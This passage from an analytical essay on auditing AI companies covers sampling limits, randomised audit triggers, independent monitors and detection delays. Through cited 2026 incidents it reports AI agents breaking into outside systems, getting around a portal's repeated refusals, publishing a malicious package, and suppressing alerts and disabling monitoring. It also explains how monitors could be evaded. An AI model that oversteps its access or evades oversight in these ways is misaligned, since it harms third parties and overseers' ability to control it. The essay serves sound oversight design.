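Four of the schedules failed when samples were small, because a small sample makes a score less certain. The auditor objects to a difference of about three points when the sample has 1,000 people, but only to a difference of almost ten points when it has 100. A company with the smaller sample can therefore exaggerate its score by five points and pass, even if the auditor checks every report. Requiring a minimum sample size solves this problem, but it also flags honest companies that have few users.

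Under periodic checks, the auditor wrongly objected to an honest company at least once in 16.5% of runs. A stricter test for ruling out sampling error reduced this to 4%, but flattering estimates then lasted for an average of 4.2 reports instead of 2.7.

None of the schedules exposed a company that knew which reports the auditor would check and made only those honest. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random choice of reports secret. On average, the auditor took 1.3 reports to catch a company that always exaggerated and 2.1 to catch one that guessed which four reports to keep honest. The second company could have escaped only by guessing all four correctly, a 1 in 495 chance, and the auditor caught it in all 30 runs.

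These results are weak evidence of how real companies behave. The simulated companies follow fixed instructions, don't weigh gains against penalties, and don't change their approach after an audit exposes them. The auditor's checks always reveal the true score. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge they can't estimate how common any of these tactics are. Some of the results also follow from the simulation's rules, since an auditor who checks only honest reports can't expose a dishonest one.

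The simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that a schedule is safe. If a simple fixed tactic defeats a schedule, a real company could probably defeat it too. But a schedule that survives all five tactics might still fail against one that wasn't simulated.

### Making triggers harder to avoid

An auditor could keep the threshold secret, but a company might infer it after a few hundred audits by noticing that sessions scoring 72 lead to questions and sessions scoring 68 never do.

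Randomising the threshold makes it harder for the company to learn which sessions will escape an audit. Suppose the auditor checks all 412 sessions that the best monitor flags, and another 800 score just below the threshold. Giving each of those 800 a 10% chance of an audit would use about 80 of the 88 audits left in the month's budget. A score of 69 would no longer guarantee that a session escapes an audit, and even a 10% chance can deter a breach if the penalty is large enough. But the extra audits would cost $400,000 a month at the price given earlier, and most would find nothing. Someone who could lower a session's score to 20 would still avoid an audit.

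Using several independent signals makes avoidance harder, because someone who has learned to avoid one may still set off another. Suppose the company has three monitors, each as good as the best one in the example, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they flag about 1,200 sessions, but the auditor can open only 500. If the auditor starts with the sessions that more than one monitor flagged and picks at random among the rest, the auditor finds about 15 problems on average. If those responsible for the bad sessions all learn to get past the same monitor, the auditor still finds about 11, but would find none if the company relied on that monitor alone.

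Real monitors share some of their blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller. More signals also mean more false alarms. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a system that combines automated investigators with classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI halts the flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. At 1,200 alerts a month, staff would have to check about 40 a day, including at night.

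Random audits can show whether a fall in flagged problems is real. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, screening flagged 16 of the 20 problems. Suppose that 12 of those 16 move below the threshold. Flagged problems would fall from 16 to four, although all 20 problems would remain. An auditor who opens one in five unflagged cases at random would then find about three problems on average, up from about one. A single sample this small could mislead, so the auditor would need to repeat it, and even that wouldn't help with very rare problems.

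For AI systems, the most direct defence is to keep the auditor's signal out of training. The company then gives up a convenient way to correct bad behaviour, and it may break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses such an accident at OpenAI. In some training of recent models, automated graders saw the models' chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, when they produced the scores used in training. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. An auditor should still check what the graders could see instead of relying on a company's policy.

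A company can't ignore everything a monitor finds, since the point of finding problems is to fix them. One compromise is for developers to use one monitor while the auditor keeps a second that the developers never see. If alerts fall by 90% on the developers' monitor and don't fall at all on the auditor's, the model has probably learned to avoid setting off the first monitor. The auditor has to keep the second monitor's results fairly vague, or developers will start to correct for those too.

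Finally, the penalty for hiding a record should be greater than the penalty for what it would reveal. If a log would expose a breach that costs the company $10 million, a $1 million fine for losing the log won't deter the company from destroying it. In Gujarat, authorities could legally close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet around 30% of the plants in the experiment didn't submit one each year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding detection by not submitting audits. The new system didn't significantly increase the share of plants that submitted them. Tougher penalties might, but they would also punish companies that lost records through an ordinary technical failure, so an auditor would need a way to tell these losses from deliberate ones.

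### Secrecy and fair notice

Secret triggers may be unfair, because companies and employees should know what the rules require before facing punishment for breaking them. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice an auditor who singles out one company or leaves another alone. The public might reasonably distrust an audit report if the auditors said only that the company had passed tests nobody could describe.

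This objection is much weaker if the auditor publishes the rules and the chance of an audit, and keeps only the selected cases secret. Auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers would repeat 20% of their readings, but not which ones, and their reports still became much more accurate. In the simulation, too, the company could know how the auditor would choose reports, as long as it didn't know which ones. An auditor can later publish the selected cases and the method of drawing them, so others can check that the choice was random.

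Warning signs are harder to disclose. An auditor who publishes the exact pattern a monitor looks for tells everyone what to avoid, and the description may end up in future models' training data. The auditor could show the current warning signs to a regulator or another independent reviewer, and publish them only after replacing them. Outsiders could then judge whether the old ones were reasonable, though a company that was audited unfairly might have to wait a year to find out why.

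## What is lost when most activity is never examined

An auditor who examines 500 of 100,000 sessions in detail covers half a percent of them, regardless of how they choose the 500. A monitor may score the other 99,500, but nobody looks at them closely. Whether this matters depends partly on what those sessions contain and partly on what people assume about them.

### Rare failures that do great harm

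Suppose a company has two problems. In 1% of its sessions, or 1,000 a month, an agent falsifies a minor test result, and each one costs $10,000 to fix. There is also a 1% chance each month that an agent will carry out an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Each problem has an expected cost of $10 million a month.

An auditor who opens 500 sessions at random will find about five falsified results, and has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one. The company can then fix the cause, so one month's audits can prevent harm in every later month. The attack happens once in 100 months on average, and when it does, the auditor has a 1 in 200 chance of opening the session that contains it. Even if the auditor opens that session, the attack has done its damage by then. Raising the chance of finding it to 50% would take 50,000 audits a month, which at $5,000 each would cost 25 times the expected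 harm.

Random audits give an unbiased estimate of the cost of both problems, but the estimate for the attack is useless. It would be zero in 19,999 months out of 20,000. In the remaining month, the auditor would open the session with the attack, count it 200 times and report $200 billion of damage. These estimates average out to $10 million a month, but the auditor would wait an average of 20,000 months, or almost 1,700 years, for one that isn't zero.

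Auditors can do better by looking for milder behaviour that tends to come before a disaster, because it is usually more common. If 200 sessions a month contain a failed attempt to reach the internet from a sealed test, 500 random audits have a 63% chance of finding at least one. There was a sign of this kind before the Hugging Face attack in July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

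Anthropic's hacking tests show how rare such failures can be. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations, or about one run in 23,500. An auditor who opened 500 of the runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have needed to open about 55,000 runs, at a cost of about $277 million.

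Anthropic found all six within two days of starting its review. The test environments were supposed to have no internet access, so the company could search for any contact with an outside system as a warning sign. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by 10 September the company had found a fourth case of a model getting into other organisations' systems without permission. Even a search of every run works only if somebody knows what to search for and searches all the right records.

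### How long a fault can last

Other faults do their harm slowly. Take a team that has stopped reviewing AI-written code properly. It has a 2% chance of a random audit each month, and an audit recognises the fault 80% of the time. The chance of discovery in any month is 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%, so the fault lasts on average

1 / 0.016 = 62.5 months,

which is more than five years. The chance that an auditor discovers it within the first year is only about 18%, and one such fault in ten would last almost twelve years.

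Few teams at an AI company stay the same for five years, so most faults like this would probably end through something like a reorganisation, without anyone finding them. The code would remain in use, though, and so would any models the team had helped to train.

The company could shorten the wait without paying for more audits by visiting every team in turn, once every 50 months. The average wait would fall to about 38 months, because no team could go unaudited for ten years through bad luck. But a fixed rotation is predictable, so it is better at catching accidental faults than deliberate ones.

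Using warning signs to choose audits shortens the wait much more. If a fall in review comments raised the team's chance of an audit to 25% a month, the average wait would be five months.

### What companies found late in 2026

The delays in some of the 2026 incidents are known almost to the day. In June, OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it asked the model to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

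Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

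Anthropic took longer to find its breaches but reported them much faster. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three by the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

| Incident | Time before the company found it | From discovery to contacting those affected | From then until the public knew |
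|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | at most 55 days | at least 29 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of three | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days | 3 days |

More auditing would mainly shorten the first of these delays, because the others depend on how a company acts on what it knows. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

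OpenAI didn't immediately tell the public about the Medicare breach, even after notifying the agency. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour along with six incident reports, none of which covered the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It makes sense not to publicise a weakness before its owner has fixed it, but anyone who took the six reports as a full list would have been wrong.

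There were warning signs before the Medicare breach, but apparently nobody in the government noticed them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). He said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

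OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on this review. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data and uses about 7,000 specialised chips.

Anthropic had evidence of the incidents in its network logs and transcripts, and said it could have done more to review both, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).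 Anthropic didn't discover its model's part in the incident until the July review. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

OpenAI and Anthropic found these incidents because the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look, not through routine audits. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI announced the attack. OpenAI's public disclosure alerted Anthropic, which is a good reason to make companies disclose incidents quickly.

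Real-time screening may be shortening the delays. Kwon told the inquiry that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. This is one case, described by the company itself, but 48 hours is much shorter than 84 days.

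The known delays probably understate the problem, because the table excludes breaches that nobody has found yet. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* notes that AI companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers discovered them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The number of incidents is as uncertain as their timing. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

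Bonta's office says these incidents may be only "the tip of the iceberg", because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri points to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

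No court has ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control, how many runs OpenAI searched and how good the search was. OpenAI also said it notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, which doesn't contradict the 80, since one incident can affect several organisations.

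California alleges that OpenAI promised constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Better screening or more audits might have caught signs that staff missed. But if staff saw the signs and managers ignored them, the company needed somebody with the authority to stop the tests.

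The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month without alerts may therefore be weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than a day's spending on OpenAI's review. The court might count violations differently. The state also wants an order changing how OpenAI operates and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

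### A distorted picture of the rest

In the example of 100,000 sessions, 20 were bad, and the monitor flagged 12 of them. Those 12 made up 2.9% of the flagged sessions. Someone who assumed that the monitor had caught everything would miss the other 8, and applying the 2.9% rate to all sessions would give an estimate of about 2,900 bad ones.

If the auditor uses the 88 remaining audits on randomly chosen unflagged sessions and finds nothing, how many problems could the rest still contain? If *f* is the share of unflagged sessions that are bad, setting the chance of 88 clean audits, (1 − *f*)<sup>88</sup>, equal to 5% gives

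*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/88</sup> ≈ 3.3%.

The auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3,300 of the unflagged sessions (3.3%) are bad, when the true number was eight. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the problems examined, that upper limit rises to about 4,200.

This limit applies only to the unflagged sessions as a whole. If one team produced 1% of them, there is a 41% chance that the sample contains none of that team's work. All of its roughly 1,000 sessions could be bad, and the auditor could still report 88 clean results. To say anything about that team, the auditor would need to sample its sessions separately.

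A good machine search of every record supports much stronger claims about rare events than a random sample does. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. If such a search catches 60% of breaches and misses each one independently, it would miss all of four breaches only 2.6% of the time, so a clean result makes four or more unlikely. No random sample of practical size could show that. But if the breaches all look alike and the search isn't designed to recognise them, it could miss all four as easily as one. The result also provides no evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, such as falsified test results.

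A distorted picture can also affect where the company spends its money. If auditors keep finding hacking attempts because the monitor was designed to detect them, managers will probably improve the defences against hacking and assume that falsified research is rare. The next monitor may then be designed to focus even more on hacking.

### False assurance

A clean report can do harm if people take it as proof of safety. Consider a company that has a 20% chance of having a serious problem, and an audit that would find such a problem 30% of the time. After a clean report, the chance that the company has the problem is

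(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

The report has some value, because the risk has fallen by a quarter, to 15%. But a board that treated that 15% as zero might approve a release it would otherwise have delayed, which could leave the public less safe than if there had been no audit. An audit that found 90% of such problems would reduce the risk to about 2%, so readers need at least a rough idea of how likely the auditor was to find a problem.

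The Medicare breach shows how an early assurance can spread. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Eight days later, a briefing for Australian ministers repeated that there was no evidence of such access. But on 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online reports listed credentials among the material the model had retrieved. The first statement may have been an honest account of an unfinished review, but the ministers had no way of knowing how much OpenAI had checked.

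Auditors sometimes examine activity that doesn't answer the question people care about. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the safeguards of the public ChatGPT product, according to Tom's Guide. If agents inside the company did this in one session in 1,000, auditing 500 random internal sessions would have a 39% chance of catching at least one case. Auditing 500 random public sessions would have at most a 0.5% chance. An auditor who found no cases in the public product would therefore learn almost nothing about the company's internal use.

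METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and explicitly said in its summary that the assessment didn't cover the model's alignment. Without that statement, some readers would probably have taken METR's involvement as a sign that the model was safe in general.

A good audit report would give readers enough information to judge what the auditor could have missed. It should include

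- the full set of activity the auditor meant to cover, how the auditor checked that the list was complete, and anything the agreement excluded
- the number of cases that machines screened, the number that people examined, and how the auditor chose them
- the highest failure rate that the random audits leave possible, for each type of problem
- how well the auditor recognised planted problems of each type
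- any periods when monitoring was off or logs were missing
- requests for access that the company refused, and which conclusions this weakened
- how long each part of the company had gone without a detailed audit.

In the example, the central passage might read: "A monitor screened all 100,000 sessions. Auditors examined the 412 it flagged and found 12 problems. They also examined 88 of the remaining 99,588, chosen at random, and found no problems, so up to 3.3% of those 99,588 could still contain one." This is less reassuring than "auditors found 12 problems, and the company has fixed them", but a reader could learn much more from it.

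The last item on the list could help someone hide a problem in a neglected team. The auditor could name those teams only to the board and the regulator, and publish just the number of teams and the longest gap.

### When partial audits are enough

Some gaps do not need filling. Many failures cause harm gradually, and the company can undo most of it afterwards. In those cases, constantly looking for the problem may be a greater burden than finding it late.

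Suppose a company has 50 teams, and a new fault in code review appears in one of them every two years. If each team has a 2% chance of being audited each month, the company does one audit a month on average, at a cost of $5,000. Raising the chance to 20% would cost another $45,000 a month and reduce the average life of a fault from 62.5 months to 6.25. If each fault does $10,000 of harm a month, the extra audits would prevent only about $23,000 of harm a month, so the company should accept that faults will last longer. The extra audits would be worth paying for only if a fault did more than about $19,000 of harm a month.

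The Medicare breach gives this view some support. The portal held no individual patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident unacceptable but its impact relatively minor. If every undetected breach were like this one, a delay of 84 days would be tolerable. But OpenAI's agent went wherever an answer seemed likely to be, and another question might have led it to a system with patients' records. An auditor deciding how much to examine has to consider what the agent could have reached as well as what it did reach.

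The calculation also assumes that the harm stays the same from month to month. That is reasonable for a few badly reviewed programs, which someone can check again later. It is much less reasonable for a fault in training, because the company may use the faulty model to write code or produce training data for the next one, which could pass the fault from model to model. Some harm also can't be undone. If an agent steals passwords, their owner can change them, but nobody can recall a model's weights once an outsider has copied them.
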